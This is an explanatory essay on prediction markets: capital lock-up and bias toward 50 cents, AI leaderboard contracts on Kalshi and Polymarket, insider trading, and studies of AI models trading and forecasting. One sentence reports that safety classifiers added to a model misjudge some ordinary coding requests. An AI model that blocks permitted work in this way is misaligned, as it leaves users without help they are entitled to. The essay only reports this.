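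Savers buy shares because companies use the money to produce something, so investors as a group can expect to gain. A prediction market only moves money between traders, so after fees they lose money as a group. Paying interest on contracts would remove one disadvantage, but a pension fund would still have no reason to prefer contracts to ordinary investments.

Gamblers accept an expected loss in return for excitement, but they want a quick result. In late March 2024, they had bet £5,190 on who would win that summer's Wimbledon and £227,421 on a minor tennis match in Naples that was already under way. Even in the 2020 US presidential election, which drew about a billion dollars in bets, 42% of the trading before the vote took place in the last week.

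Professionals trade to profit from other people's mistakes, and they need a large market to do so. Being right by 1% in a billion-dollar market earns $10 million, twice what being right by 10% earns in a $50 million market. Without savers and gamblers, professionals would have to trade with each other, which Whitaker and Mazlish compare to joining a poker table full of champions. Prices can then stay wrong because correcting them is not worth the trouble. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents, its fair price is 60 cents, and $100 of buying would close the gap. The buyer can expect to make about $9, which hardly pays for the research.

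Whitaker and Mazlish argue that companies have little need to use prediction markets to insure against an event, because they mostly care about how the event affects prices, such as interest rates or exchange rates, and can already insure against changes in those.

Whitaker and Mazlish did not expect prediction markets to expand dramatically even if every legal obstacle disappeared. Advocates usually blamed regulation for the markets' small size, but the two replied that prediction markets were legal in Britain, where the betting exchange Betfair still offered only a few dozen election markets. Its users had about £12 million at stake on the next US presidential election, roughly as much as on one cricket match.

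The expansion came within two years. Scott Alexander's January 2026 *Mantic Monday* column on Astral Codex Ten reports that monthly volume had risen from millions of dollars to billions. By July, Kalshi and Polymarket had millions of active users and valuations in the tens of billions of dollars, according to *Are Prediction Markets Doomed to Fail?* (Burch, 2026).

But much of the new trading was sports betting, which made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's in Alexander's figures. In *Prediction Markets Need Prestige*, Hanania concludes that the growth disproved Whitaker and Mazlish's main thesis but supported some of their larger points. The exchanges attracted gamblers with fast contracts on popular topics, which is consistent with Whitaker and Mazlish's claim that gamblers would avoid slow contracts on obscure ones.

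Regulation mattered more than Whitaker and Mazlish had thought. Hanania credits a new US administration that left the exchanges largely alone. In 2021, Alexander had found it implausible that any administration would let them offer sports betting so freely. He thinks regulation also explains much of the difference between the two exchanges, because American regulators tolerated bets on sport but disliked bets on war, and Polymarket had operated mostly offshore.

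Trading outside sport probably grew a lot too. If Kalshi's volume was at least $1 billion a month, the 19% outside sport came to at least $190 million a month. In spring 2024, only ten contracts on the whole exchange had volumes above $100,000. However, some of the growth was in contracts from which an observer learns little of importance. Astral Codex Ten mentions a Polymarket contract on how many times Elon Musk would post on Twitter in a week, which drew $686,000, more than twice as much as the Anthropic contract drew in eleven weeks.

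Another contract was on whether Iran's supreme leader would lose power by the end of the month. Several thousand people had put $6 million into it, and Alexander thought they had probably found the most accurate probability possible with existing knowledge. The contract suited gamblers because its subject was famous and its deadline was a few weeks away, and the gamblers gave professionals someone to trade against.

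Gamblers' money directly improves prices only in the contracts they bet on. Someone who bets on football every weekend might indirectly help a contract on AI that nobody trades, because his losses attract trading firms to the exchange, and those firms can then quote prices on other contracts at little extra cost. Susquehanna, a large trading firm, had joined Kalshi by April 2024. Whitaker and Mazlish welcomed this as a test of their theory, though they thought the markets lacked savers and gamblers more than they lacked firms like Susquehanna.

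Whether the AI bubble would pop and whether building larger models would lead to AGI were two of the questions Alexander most wanted answered. He noted that many such questions take a long time to resolve, depend on other events or are hard to judge. Whitaker and Mazlish expected gamblers to ignore contracts like these, and their argument has held up much better for such contracts than for the prediction market industry as a whole.

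### Why distant contracts drift towards 50 cents

Contracts that take a long time to resolve have a further problem, which is that their prices tend to be wrong in a predictable direction. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, studied more than 500,000 trades in 1,787 markets on Intrade, an early online exchange. The markets opened between 2002 and 2007, and most ran for more than a month. The two economists compared the prices with how often the events happened:

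| Price of "yes" | How often the event happened, all markets | Political markets only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 cents | 15.3% | 10.9% |
| 80 cents | 87.4% | 92.8% |

Prices were too close to 50 cents, so contracts on unlikely events cost too much and contracts on likely ones too little. Researchers call this the favourite–longshot bias, after a similar pattern in horse racing. It was stronger in trades made more than 100 days before the market closed.

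Page and Clemen's explanation is that traders' money is locked up until the contract resolves. Suppose a "yes" contract costs P, and a dollar invested elsewhere would grow to d by the time the contract resolves. A trader who thinks the probability of "yes" is q should then buy "yes" only if q is above d × P, and buy "no" only if q is below 1 − d × (1 − P).

Suppose "yes" costs 80 cents and d is 1.1. Buying "yes" makes sense only for someone who puts the chance above 88%, and buying "no" only for someone who puts it below 78%. Someone who puts it at 85% therefore stays out, while someone who puts it at 75% buys "no". This usually keeps out more buyers of "yes" than of "no", so the price falls. At 20 cents the effect is reversed, because people who put the chance at 15% don't buy "no", and the price rises.

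The longer the wait, the higher the price of "yes" that informed traders may leave uncorrected, even on an event they know is impossible. The next table gives the highest such price:

| Time until resolution | Traders who can earn 4% a year elsewhere | Traders who can earn 10% a year elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 4 cents | 9 cents |
| 3 years | 11 cents | 25 cents |
| 5 years | 18 cents | 38 cents |
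| 10 years | 32 cents | 61 cents |

Prices reach these limits only if someone is willing to buy "yes" at that level. Still, a five-year contract about AI could trade at 15 cents even if informed traders gave the event almost no chance.

Lock-up does not explain all of Page and Clemen's findings. If savings pay 5%, nobody should pay 97 cents for a contract that resolves a year later, yet people on Intrade made such trades, and prices near zero and a dollar were fairly accurate. Page and Clemen suspect that those traders were betting for fun or trying to influence how others interpreted the price. They also could not explain why the bias was worst in politics. Manski's model produces the same kind of bias without any delay, so some of it might remain even if traders lost nothing by waiting.

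### Why traders leave the error alone

A predictable error should attract traders who profit by removing it, which economists call arbitrage. To test how much such traders could have made, Page and Clemen found the bias in the earlier half of the markets, then applied a simple strategy to the later half, buying everything above 50 cents and selling everything below. It earned an average of 9.55%. But a trader who demanded 25% a year for tying up her money would have gained nothing, and a more elaborate strategy stopped being profitable at a required return of 15% a year.

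Few savers demand that much, but successful traders might. A trader who makes 2% on each trade and can use the same money five times a year earns about 10%. She gives up that return if she ties up her money in one contract for a year, so the people best able to correct the price of a long-dated contract also lose the most by doing so. Prediction markets are also usually too small to interest large investors with more patience.

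If other traders correct the price before the market resolves, she can sell her contracts to them then. But she cannot count on this when they have the same reason to stay away.

### Interest, loans and contracts on the price itself

Markets can reduce this problem by paying interest on the money that traders have tied up, as Kalshi and Polymarket now do. In the example with an 80-cent contract, a trader who could earn 10% elsewhere stayed out if she put the probability between 78% and 88%. With 4% interest on her stake, that range narrows to 79% to 85%.

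Paying interest restored most of the lost accuracy among Maresca's simulated traders, but the bias on long-term contracts remained at Intrade, which paid a bank's rate of interest on balances above $20,000. Page and Clemen suggest that the threshold excluded too many people or that the rate was far too low for active traders. A bank's rate compensates people who would otherwise keep their money in savings, but they have little reason to trade in a prediction market.

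A sponsor's subsidy cannot replace interest. Suppose the trader in the example of Hanson's rule has to wait four years and could earn 5% a year elsewhere. A contract that she expects to pay 80 cents on average is worth about 66 cents to her today, so she stops buying when the price reaches 66 cents. If the sponsor raised b, she would buy more contracts but stop at the same price, and the sponsor would pay more for a forecast that was still 14 points too low. If the program paid 5% interest on her stake, she would again buy until the price reached 80 cents.

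A trader could also borrow part of a contract's price and keep more of her savings in shares. For an 80-cent contract, she might pay 20 cents and borrow 60. But the contract is poor security for the loan. A lender who can claim nothing else would lose the whole 60 cents if the event didn't happen. If the chance of that is 20%, the lender must charge at least 25% interest to break even. A trader who pledges other assets can borrow at a lower rate, but the loan then depends on her wealth, as Colbourn found when he tried to borrow for his bet on extinction.

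An exchange can safely free some of its traders' money without lending them any. Hanson noted in 2003 that a market should let people use earlier bets as security for later ones. Suppose someone buys "no" on two of the Anthropic outcomes, paying 94.9 cents for the $1.25–1.5 trillion range and 85 cents for the $1.75–2 trillion range, or about $1.80 in total. The company's value cannot fall in both ranges, so at least one of the contracts must pay a dollar. The exchange could return that dollar immediately, since only the other 80 cents is at risk.

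Another approach is to trade derivatives, which are contracts whose payment depends on the price of something else. A one-year derivative could pay according to next December's price for a contract on what AI will do by 2036. Traders would wait one year instead of ten. MichaelStJules's suggestion of betting on how a forecast will move is similar.

By November 2026, Polymarket also offered perpetual futures ("perps") on stocks, cryptocurrencies, indices, commodities and companies that had not yet gone public. These contracts have no expiry date, and traders usually put up only part of the value they are betting on. People can use them to bet for years on an AI company's value, but the contracts do not give a probability for a distant event.

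A derivative on a distant contract would also be easy to manipulate if few people traded the contract itself. Suppose the program with b at 100 quotes 50 cents and the event has a 50% chance. A trader can push the price to 80 cents by paying $91.60 for contracts worth $69.30 on average, an expected loss of about $22. If he also holds a derivative that pays $1 for every cent the price rises, he collects $30 on it. Basing the derivative on the average price over several weeks would give other traders time to push the price back down, but only if some were still watching a contract that resolves in 2036.

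## Markets on AI models, and AI systems as traders

The most heavily traded contracts on AI settle within months, usually according to which company's model leads a public leaderboard on a given date. By 14 August 2026, people had traded more than $8.72 million on Kalshi over which company would have the best AI at the end of the year, according to *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026), an article in the Brazilian sports newspaper Lance!. Prices then implied a 66.2% chance for Anthropic, 14.5% for OpenAI and 9.4% for xAI.

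Kalshi settles this contract using LM Arena, also known as Chatbot Arena. Users of the site ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method similar to the one used for chess ratings turns the votes into a score for each model.

### What people trade

Traders put less money into other contracts on AI, and almost none into some. The Polymarket volumes in the table come from Accrue's *Which company will have the best AI model for coding* and Struct's *Will any AI model reach 1600 Coding Arena Score* and *Will any AI model reach 1560 Coding Arena Score*.

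| Contract | Volume | What decides it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best AI at the end of 2026 (Kalshi) | $8.72 million by August 2026 | Rank in users' votes |
| Best coding model at the end of 2025 (Polymarket) | $4.4 million in total | Rank on LiveBench, a set of tests |
| Anthropic has the best model at the end of June 2026 (Polymarket) | $1.86 million in June 2026 | Rank on a leaderboard |
| Anthropic's valuation reaches $1.75 trillion by the end of 2026 (Polymarket) | $332,000 in June 2026 | What investors will pay |
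| Any model scores 1560 for coding on LM Arena by the end of 2026 (Polymarket) | $1,151 in June 2026 | A score |

The three largest contracts depend only on how companies' models rank. The same company could win if every company's models became twice as good or if none improved at all. Their prices therefore indicate which company is likely to be ahead, but almost nothing about what AI will be able to do.

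The contract on an LM Arena score of 1560 comes closest to measuring ability, but only 29 people had traded it. Even that score is partly relative, because it comes from comparisons between models. It shows how often a model beats its rivals, but not which programs it can write.

Trading volume can also give a misleading picture of what traders care about. OpenAI won the 2025 coding contract, but almost half of the trading was on Alibaba ($1.1 million) and Z.ai ($1 million), both of which lost. Some of those traders were presumably buying "no" for 98 or 99 cents on companies with little chance of winning. That trade earns a small return and doesn't require an opinion about which model is best.

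Release dates depend on a company's decisions as well as its engineering. Under *MODELRELEASE*, Kalshi's rules for contracts on model releases, a closed beta does not count as a release, but a release to only some paying members does. A contract on GPT-4's release would therefore have stayed open throughout the months OpenAI spent evaluating the finished model. A company could also satisfy such a contract by giving an unfinished model to a few subscribers.

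Valuations can change sharply without any change in the models. When the Pentagon called Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in early 2026, traders on one exchange cut their forecast of the company's value from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then raised it back within a day or two. Astral Codex Ten reports that Polymarket's probability of Anthropic reaching $500 billion that year fell from 90% to 76%, then recovered to 83%. Traders were judging a legal dispute and its effect on customers.

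Contracts on AI adoption would measure use instead. Crypto.com, a trading company, and PYMNTS, a publisher that surveys consumers and businesses, plan contracts that settle on PYMNTS's monthly and quarterly figures. PYMNTS's *The AI Prediction Market* still had placeholder contract titles in September 2026. For figures about companies, PYMNTS's *Settlement Source Documentation* allows only primary sources, such as regulatory filings and earnings releases, and leaves decisions to the research team rather than its automated software. PYMNTS would help create the contracts and also produce the figures that settle them, so traders would have to trust its surveys and its staff's discretion.

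A contract on whether a company will declare that it has reached artificial general intelligence is even less a test of ability, because the company chooses the definition and the timing, and may gain or lose commercially by using the term.

### The LiveBench contract, clause by clause

A market's rules can matter a lot. For example, Kalshi's contract on the best coding model at the end of 2026 settles on LiveBench's "Coding Average", which combines tests of writing and completing code. LiveBench regularly rewrites its questions so that models cannot succeed by memorising the answers.

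Kalshi's *CODINGMODEL* uses the leaderboard ranking at 10:00 a.m. Eastern Time on the chosen date, here 31 December. A "yes" contract on a company pays a dollar if that company has the top-ranked model then. Trading stops at the same time, so people can watch the leaderboard while they trade, right up to the deadline.

A better model released on 30 December would help its maker only if LiveBench tested it and posted the score by the next morning. Leading the table for the previous 364 days would not help a company.

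Kalshi ignores any revision to LiveBench's rankings after the deadline. If LiveBench later found that it had marked the leading model's answers wrongly, the contract would still treat that model as the winner. Revisions before the deadline do count, and a new set of questions could change the order of two close models even if neither model had changed.

If companies tie for first place, Kalshi splits the dollar payout equally among them, rounding down to a whole cent. With three companies tied, "yes" on each pays 33 cents and "no" pays 67. If LiveBench's table is unavailable and nobody can determine the result, Kalshi decides the payouts under its general rulebook. Polymarket's 2025 coding contract would have stayed open until the table came back, or used another source if it never did. Polymarket's contract on a coding score of 1600 resolves "no" if LM Arena's table disappears for good,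 so people who bet "yes" could lose their money even if a model could easily reach that score.

The most surprising result would be a win for a company without a contract. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), a report from a Taiwanese news service, counted nine companies with contracts and noted that all nine contracts would then fall to zero. Kalshi's rules have no separate clause for this case, but none is needed because "yes" pays only on the company that leads. Anyone who held "no" on any of the nine would collect a dollar per contract.

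This could realistically happen. In late August, the leading models scored as follows:

| Place | Model | Company | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 85.99 |
| 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 83.94 |
| 3 | GPT-5.2 Codex | OpenAI | 83.62 |
| 4 | GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 82.91 |
| 5 | Smaug-Agentic | Abacus.AI | 82.47 |
| 9 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 81.45 |
| 16 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | 78.89 |

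Abacus.AI had no contract on Kalshi. It had made Smaug-Agentic by further training Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the new model scored about one point higher than the original. If a small company can climb four places by further training another company's model, the eventual winner does not have to be a company that can afford to train a model from scratch.

Because an unlisted company could win, the nine "yes" contracts should together be worth less than a dollar. If the chance of that is 9.5%, they are worth 90.5 cents. A trader who buys all nine for 95 cents, thinking that one of them must pay a dollar, should expect to lose money.

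### Sixty cents against 35 percent

In late August, buyers were bidding nearly 60 cents for "yes" on Anthropic. 商傳媒 compared this price with the estimates of a panel of eight, whose medians were 35.0% for Anthropic, 36.7% for OpenAI and 9.5% for an unlisted company.

商傳媒 does not name the eight panelists or give any record of their earlier forecasts. It calls them experts and also an "AI jury", which it explains as people from different fields who assess questions about AI, but "AI jury" could also describe eight language models. Without knowing whether the panelists were people or models, a reader cannot treat their view as expert opinion that contradicts the market.

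The panel's main argument, made by seven of its eight members, was that OpenAI had not yet released a version of GPT-5.6 under Codex, its brand for coding models. The older GPT-5.2 Codex was only 0.32 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol, so a Codex version of GPT-5.6 could plausibly make up the 2.05 points between OpenAI and Anthropic. Google had fallen well behind, but the panel still considered it a contender because it was the only other company that had ever led the table.

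Traders may have given more weight to the four months Anthropic had to release something better. Their opinion had changed little since June, when Solflare's *Which AI company will have the best coding model* showed Anthropic at 62%, OpenAI at 31% and Google at 6%.

Lock-up is unlikely to explain the disagreement. If a "no" contract on Anthropic cost about 40 cents and the panel was right, the contract was worth 65 cents on average, a gain of more than 60% in four months. Anyone who trusted the panel and had an account should have bought it. The traders who set the price had either not heard of the panel or thought its estimate was wrong. The contract's result will do little to show whether the traders or the panel had the more sensible estimate. The traders would score about 0.8 bits better than the panel if Anthropic wins, and the panel would score 0.7 bits better than the traders if anyone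 else does.

The previous year's contract is no better as evidence. In December 2025, Robinhood's *Which AI company will have the best coding model* listed OpenAI at 72 cents for Kalshi's contract on 1 January 2026. OpenAI won Polymarket's contract for the day before, which used the same LiveBench table. But a favourite should usually win when only weeks remain and there are three companies to choose from.

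### Leaderboards as judges

Anyone can look up the winner on a leaderboard, which seems to prevent arguments like those Alexander and Vitor had about llamas and red basketballs. But the leaderboard's operators still choose the questions, the version of each model and how to calculate the score.

LM Arena's scores, for instance, can separate models that voters barely distinguish. On the usual scale, a model with a lead of R points should win a share of comparisons equal to

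1 / (1 + 10^(−R/400))

If the top model leads by 20 points, voters would prefer it to the second-placed model only 53% of the time. A contract on which model ranks first pays the same whether the lead is 20 points or 200.

An early set of rules, Kalshi's *TOPMODEL*, shows that an exchange may need several tie-breaks to name one winner. The contract used "Rank (UB)", a ranking that lets models share first place when there are too few votes to separate them statistically. Kalshi then broke ties by the exact score, then by the number of votes, and finally in favour of the model released earlier. Kalshi needed a single winner to pay out the contract, so the tie-breaks placed one model above another even when the votes could not support a difference.

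Companies can also influence their scores by choosing what to submit. Singh and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many unreleased models in private and publish only the results they liked. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. Chatbot Arena's operators replied that any company could submit more models, so testing more of them was not unfair to the others, and that publishing scores for models nobody could use made no sense.

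Luck alone can make this sort of selection raise a company's score. Suppose a company submits 27 equally good versions, and each measured score has a typical random error of 10 points. The highest-scoring version will appear about 20 points better than it really is. New votes after the public release would gradually remove that error, but the company would keep the advantage of having learned from thousands of votes what kind of answer people on the site prefer. The operators' reply is a reasonable defence of their fairness to companies, but it isn't a reason to trust the ranking as a measure of ability.

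Safety measures can also affect a score. Anthropic had to suspend Claude Fable 5 in June because of American export controls, and restored it on 1 July with added safety classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests but also misjudge some ordinary coding requests. According to 商傳媒, some experts think the score of 85.99 already includes the classifiers' effect. Kalshi's rules do not specify which version LiveBench has to test, so a change to the classifiers could in principle decide the contract's outcome.

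Such conditions can have a large effect on a model's score. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system has to work out unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that presents the puzzles to a model and carries out its moves, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The foundation treats the first figure as the fair comparison between companies.

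Suppose someone had written a contract on whether any AI would score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026. Traders who expected the standard harness to be used would have disagreed with those who had read the headlines about whether "no" or "yes" had won. The standard-harness score and the headline score are both real, and they differ by 37 points because of the harness, which a contract writer could easily have left unspecified. Polymarket's contracts on coding scores avoid one such problem by stating that "style control", LM Arena's correction for the length and formatting of answers, must be off.

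Even when contracts have careful rules, people who don't read them can mistake different bets for the same one. Prediction Hunt, a site that compares odds, lists two contracts in its *Market Rulebook* under the question of which company will have the best coding model at the end of 2026. Kalshi's is the LiveBench contract, while Polymarket's pays on the first company to reach 1550 points on LM Arena, in the ranking for all text rather than code. The site averages the two into a 37.8% chance for Anthropic and displays a "spread" of 22.5%. A trader who tried to profit from that spread by buying Anthropic at the lower price and betting against it at the higher one would lose both bets if Google reached 1550 first while Anthropic led LiveBench.

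### Trading by insiders

To limit insider trading, Kalshi's *Source Agency Trading Prohibitions* bars people from trading a contract if they work for the "source agency" (the organisation whose information settles the contract), have important non-public information, or can influence the outcome.

Which employees are barred from trading depends on the contract. For release dates, Kalshi makes the AI company the source agency, so everyone who works there is barred. For the coding contract, the source agency is LiveBench, so an OpenAI employee may trade unless they know something important or can affect the result. That condition is much harder for the exchange to check. An engineer who has seen the next model's test scores clearly may not trade, but the rule is less clear for someone in sales who has only noticed that the engineers seem optimistic.

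People who can influence an outcome can profit from betting on it without secret information. A manager who holds "no" on a release date could profit by delaying the release a week. Abacus.AI's staff could buy "no" on all nine listed companies, then try to reach the top of the table. Kalshi sets a position accountability level of $25,000 for each member on each company. On American exchanges, a trader above such a level may have to explain the position, which helps expose very large bets but not small ones.

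American regulators have begun to bring insider-trading cases over prediction markets. On 23 April 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates Kalshi, announced a case against a service member over contracts on Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader, according to a note from the law firm Katten. That case concerned knowledge from government service, but an AI company employee who trades on a secret launch date is in a similar position.

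Some economists defend insider trading because it makes prices more accurate. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of coming out this month, and a dealer quotes prices to anyone who wants to bet on it. One trader in ten works at the company and knows the answer, while the others are equally likely to buy or sell. Because a purchase is slightly more likely if the model is coming out, the dealer's estimate should rise to 55% after one purchase. Once purchases outnumber sales by ten, it should reach 88%, and the public would have learned most of what the insiders know.

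The dealer, however, has to charge 55 cents for "yes" and pay only 45 for it to avoid losing money to the insiders. Outsiders therefore lose 5 cents on average whenever they trade. If half of them leave, insiders make up 18% of the remaining traders, and the dealer has to widen the prices to 59 and 41 cents. More outsiders may then leave, until the insiders have nobody left to profit from and the price no longer provides any information.

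Insider trading seems to do more harm than good in markets on claims about AI capability. Insiders know most about the next few weeks, and learning of a launch a few days before the public is valuable to traders but rarely to anyone else. Contracts that last a year or more need outsiders who study public evidence, and those people may avoid an exchange where they have often lost to company staff.

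The best argument for letting insiders trade is that their trades might give a useful early warning of dangerous abilities that companies keep secret for months. But a rise in the price would show only that an anonymous trader expects a company to announce a high score, not what the model can do or whether the trader has tested it. A rule requiring companies to report such abilities would provide more information, without other traders losing money to insiders.

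### Six models with $10,000 each

AI systems also trade on these exchanges, which lets researchers test them on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GLM-4.7 and two versions of Grok.

Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received current prices, its positions, recent results and a summary of its past wins and losses. It could search the web, write notes for itself, and buy or sell, but it could put no more than 15% of its account into any one market. On Kalshi, all six models chose from the same 29 series of contracts, on subjects ranging from the weather and currencies to rankings of AI models.

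All six models lost money over 57 days, with losses ranging from 16.0% to 30.8% and averaging 22.6%. Zhang and colleagues found that models did better when their first predictions were accurate and they capitalized on the correct ones. Doing more research did not help.

The same models lost only 1.1% on average on Polymarket, where they started trading on 9 February. The shorter period explains only part of the difference, since a loss of 22.6% in 57 days is equivalent to roughly 11% in the 28 days they spent on Polymarket. The models could also search all of Polymarket for contracts to trade, which let them avoid unfamiliar subjects. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a platform's design strongly affects which models succeed.

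A model can lose money on Kalshi without forecasting badly. The researchers valued each position at the price for which the model could sell it immediately. At the prices in Kalshi's example, a contract bought for 74 cents would immediately be valued at 71 cents, a loss of 4%. If a model put 15% of its account into such a trade and then sold the position at that price, it would lose 0.6% of the account. About 40 of these round trips would produce the average loss of 22.6%, even if all the model's forecasts were as good as the market's. Each model made a decision every 15 to 45 minutes, which gave it between 1,800 and 5,500 opportunities to reverse a trade.

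Four newer models traded with simulated money for the last three days of the study. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gained 6.02% on Polymarket, the best return in the study. It made no trades on Kalshi, so its return there was zero, which was still better than that of any of the six models that had traded with real money. Three days is far too short to show that it was a good forecaster on either exchange.

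### Why profit is a noisy measure of skill

Suppose a trader stakes $100 on each of 50 unrelated events, buying contracts at 50 cents when each event is really 55% likely. This is a good advantage, and her expected profit is $500, but she still has about a 20% chance of losing money overall. A trader who picks contracts at random at fair prices has a 44% chance of being ahead after the same number of bets.

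Profit is even noisier for bets at long odds. On Prophet Arena, another test of AI forecasters, OpenAI's o3-mini gave Toronto's football club a 30% chance of winning a match when the market price implied 11%. Toronto won, and the bet returned nine times the stake, according to the University of Chicago's *Breaking New Ground in Machine Learning and AI*. That one win would have covered eight equal losing bets, but it could have been luck, even if Toronto's true chance was only 11%.

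The percentage of winning trades isn't a reliable measure either, because it ignores the prices paid. One version of Grok made a profit on 71.4% of the contracts it held to settlement on Polymarket, the best figure in Prediction Arena. A trader with that record would do very well buying contracts at 60 cents, but would lose about a fifth of their money buying them at 90 cents.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, propose scoring the probabilities themselves. Their method uses the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. They subtract the forecaster's score from the score of the market price, and call the difference alpha:

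alpha = (market price − result)² − (forecast − result)²

If the market price is 60 cents and a forecaster says 80%, her alpha is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12 if the event happens and 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28 if it does not. A forecaster who copies the market scores zero. How much money a forecaster bets and when she sells don't affect her score. On average, she scores best by reporting what she believes.

Even with this measure, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that it takes about 350 resolved questions to have an 80% chance of detecting an average alpha of 0.02, and roughly four times as many to detect 0.01. An average alpha of 0.02 is a large advantage. When a forecaster's probability is exactly right, the average alpha is the square of the market's error, so prices would typically have to be wrong by about 14 percentage points to produce an alpha of 0.02. In the example above, the 80% forecast has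 an average alpha of 0.8 × 0.12 − 0.2 × 0.28 = 0.04, which is the square of the market's error of 0.2.

The calculation is more useful than the paper's comparison of AI agents. The introduction describes a live trial, but according to the abstract, the agents' results come from a simulation and live results will follow. The figure of 350 assumes that the questions are unrelated, so ten questions about the same election would count for little more than one.

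Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 Polymarket questions that had already resolved, with no web search and no market prices. On the later half of the questions, the four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192 (lower is better). Using the overall share of "yes" results as the probability for every question would have scored about 0.216. The smaller of the two Qwen models did worse than that, and the larger was not clearly better.

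Newer Claude models were no better than older ones, and Opus 4.6 was slightly worse than Opus 4.1. The models may also have seen some of the answers in training. Li and colleagues treated questions that resolved on or after 30 June 2025 as too recent for the models to know, but they list training data up to January 2026 for Sonnet 4.6.

The study shows that the models knew little about the future from training alone. A person forecasting from memory, without reading the news, might not do much better. The study leaves open how the models would do with current information, and it does not compare them with the market's prices, which is the comparison that matters to a trader.

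### Systems that beat the market

Systems built for forecasting have done much better since. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Their developers build on models from the large AI companies. Some have several models investigate different parts of a question and then debate the answer. Mantic, a British company, buys data that the public models cannot easily read. Developers can also test a system on past events by giving it only the information available at the time, then change its instructions and try again.

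FutureSearch, whose system came fifth, had also gained 6% on Kalshi since June, starting with $100,000. A developer at Preseen, which did not reach the top five, turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months, the sixth-best return in the exchange's history. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* names him as Theo Summer, a co-founder, and says he used AI tools.

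Luck is a less likely explanation here than for Toronto's win. If all prices were fair, the average result of any strategy would be $35, so the chance of turning $35 into $1.94 million would be at most 1 in 55,000. But exchanges have millions of users, and if a million of them gambled that boldly, about 18 would succeed by chance. Very few do, and it would be a coincidence if one of the lucky ones ran a forecasting company. He probably found mistakes in Kalshi's prices. It is harder to tell how much of the work was his and how much was the AI's.

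*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports similar stories from a conference on prediction markets that June. Another founder told Alexander that his system was beating the stock market by 25% and had beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. Alexander believed these claims, though he granted that the stock market result could be luck. People whose systems had lost money also had less reason to go to a conference and talk about it.

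These profits are consistent with the losses in Prediction Arena. Zhang and colleagues ran that test several months earlier and deliberately gave ordinary models only basic tools. A specialised system that bets only when its probability estimate is far from the market price can perform differently from an ordinary model that trades every half hour, even if both use the same language model for reasoning.

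An AI system that can research a contract for a dollar could make it worthwhile to trade on pricing errors that are now too small to repay a professional's research. This might improve prices more in contracts with 29 traders than in those with millions of dollars in them.

But Preseen's other co-founder, Veniamin Veselovsky, told the Straits Times that AI systems would soon dominate these exchanges, leaving little profit for ordinary people without expensive tools. If those people stop trading, the systems can profit only from each other. A sponsor who wants a forecast of AI progress might then do better to pay for one directly.

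## How forecasts of AI progress have scored, with and without stakes

People have forecast AI progress for money, for points and for no reward. Enough questions have resolved since 2021 to show anyone thinking of paying for such forecasts some of the ways they go wrong.

### The Brier score and calibration

The Brier score, averaged over many questions, measures how far a forecaster's probabilities were from what happened. Calibration is a narrower test of whether, for example, events they gave an 80% chance happened about 80% of the time.

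Suppose three people forecast the same ten AI milestones, and five of them happen. Maya gives every milestone a 50% chance. Tom gives 80% to five milestones, four of which happen, and 20% to the other five, one of which happens. Rosa gives 95% to the milestones Tom put at 80%, and 5% to the rest.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Well calibrated? | Brier score (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
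| Maya | 50% throughout | Yes | 0.25 |
| Tom | 80% or 20% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Rosa | 95% or 5% | No, overconfident | 0.18 |

Maya's forecasts are perfectly calibrated but useless, because she gives every milestone the same probability. Tom's eight good forecasts score 0.04 each and his two bad ones score 0.64 each, for an average of 0.16. Rosa scores better than Tom on the eight, but each of her two misses scores 0.90.

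The score also depends on how predictable the questions are. If one event in ten happens, someone who says 10% every time scores 0.09 without knowing which events are more likely. Two scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same questions, and preferably from forecasts made at the same time.

### A cash contest on four benchmarks

In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, opened a contest on Hypermind, a site that pays people for accurate forecasts. Entrants predicted the best AI score on four benchmarks in June of each of the next four years, with $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI Forecasting One Year In*, compared the first year's forecasts with the results:

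| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH, competition problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice exams | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2, video | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10, robustness to misleading images | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The MATH and MMLU results were both far outside the ranges the forecasters considered likely. Steinhardt suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done worse, though he had no recorded forecasts to check. He himself had been surprised in 2021 that the contest's forecasters expected more than 50% on MATH by 2025.

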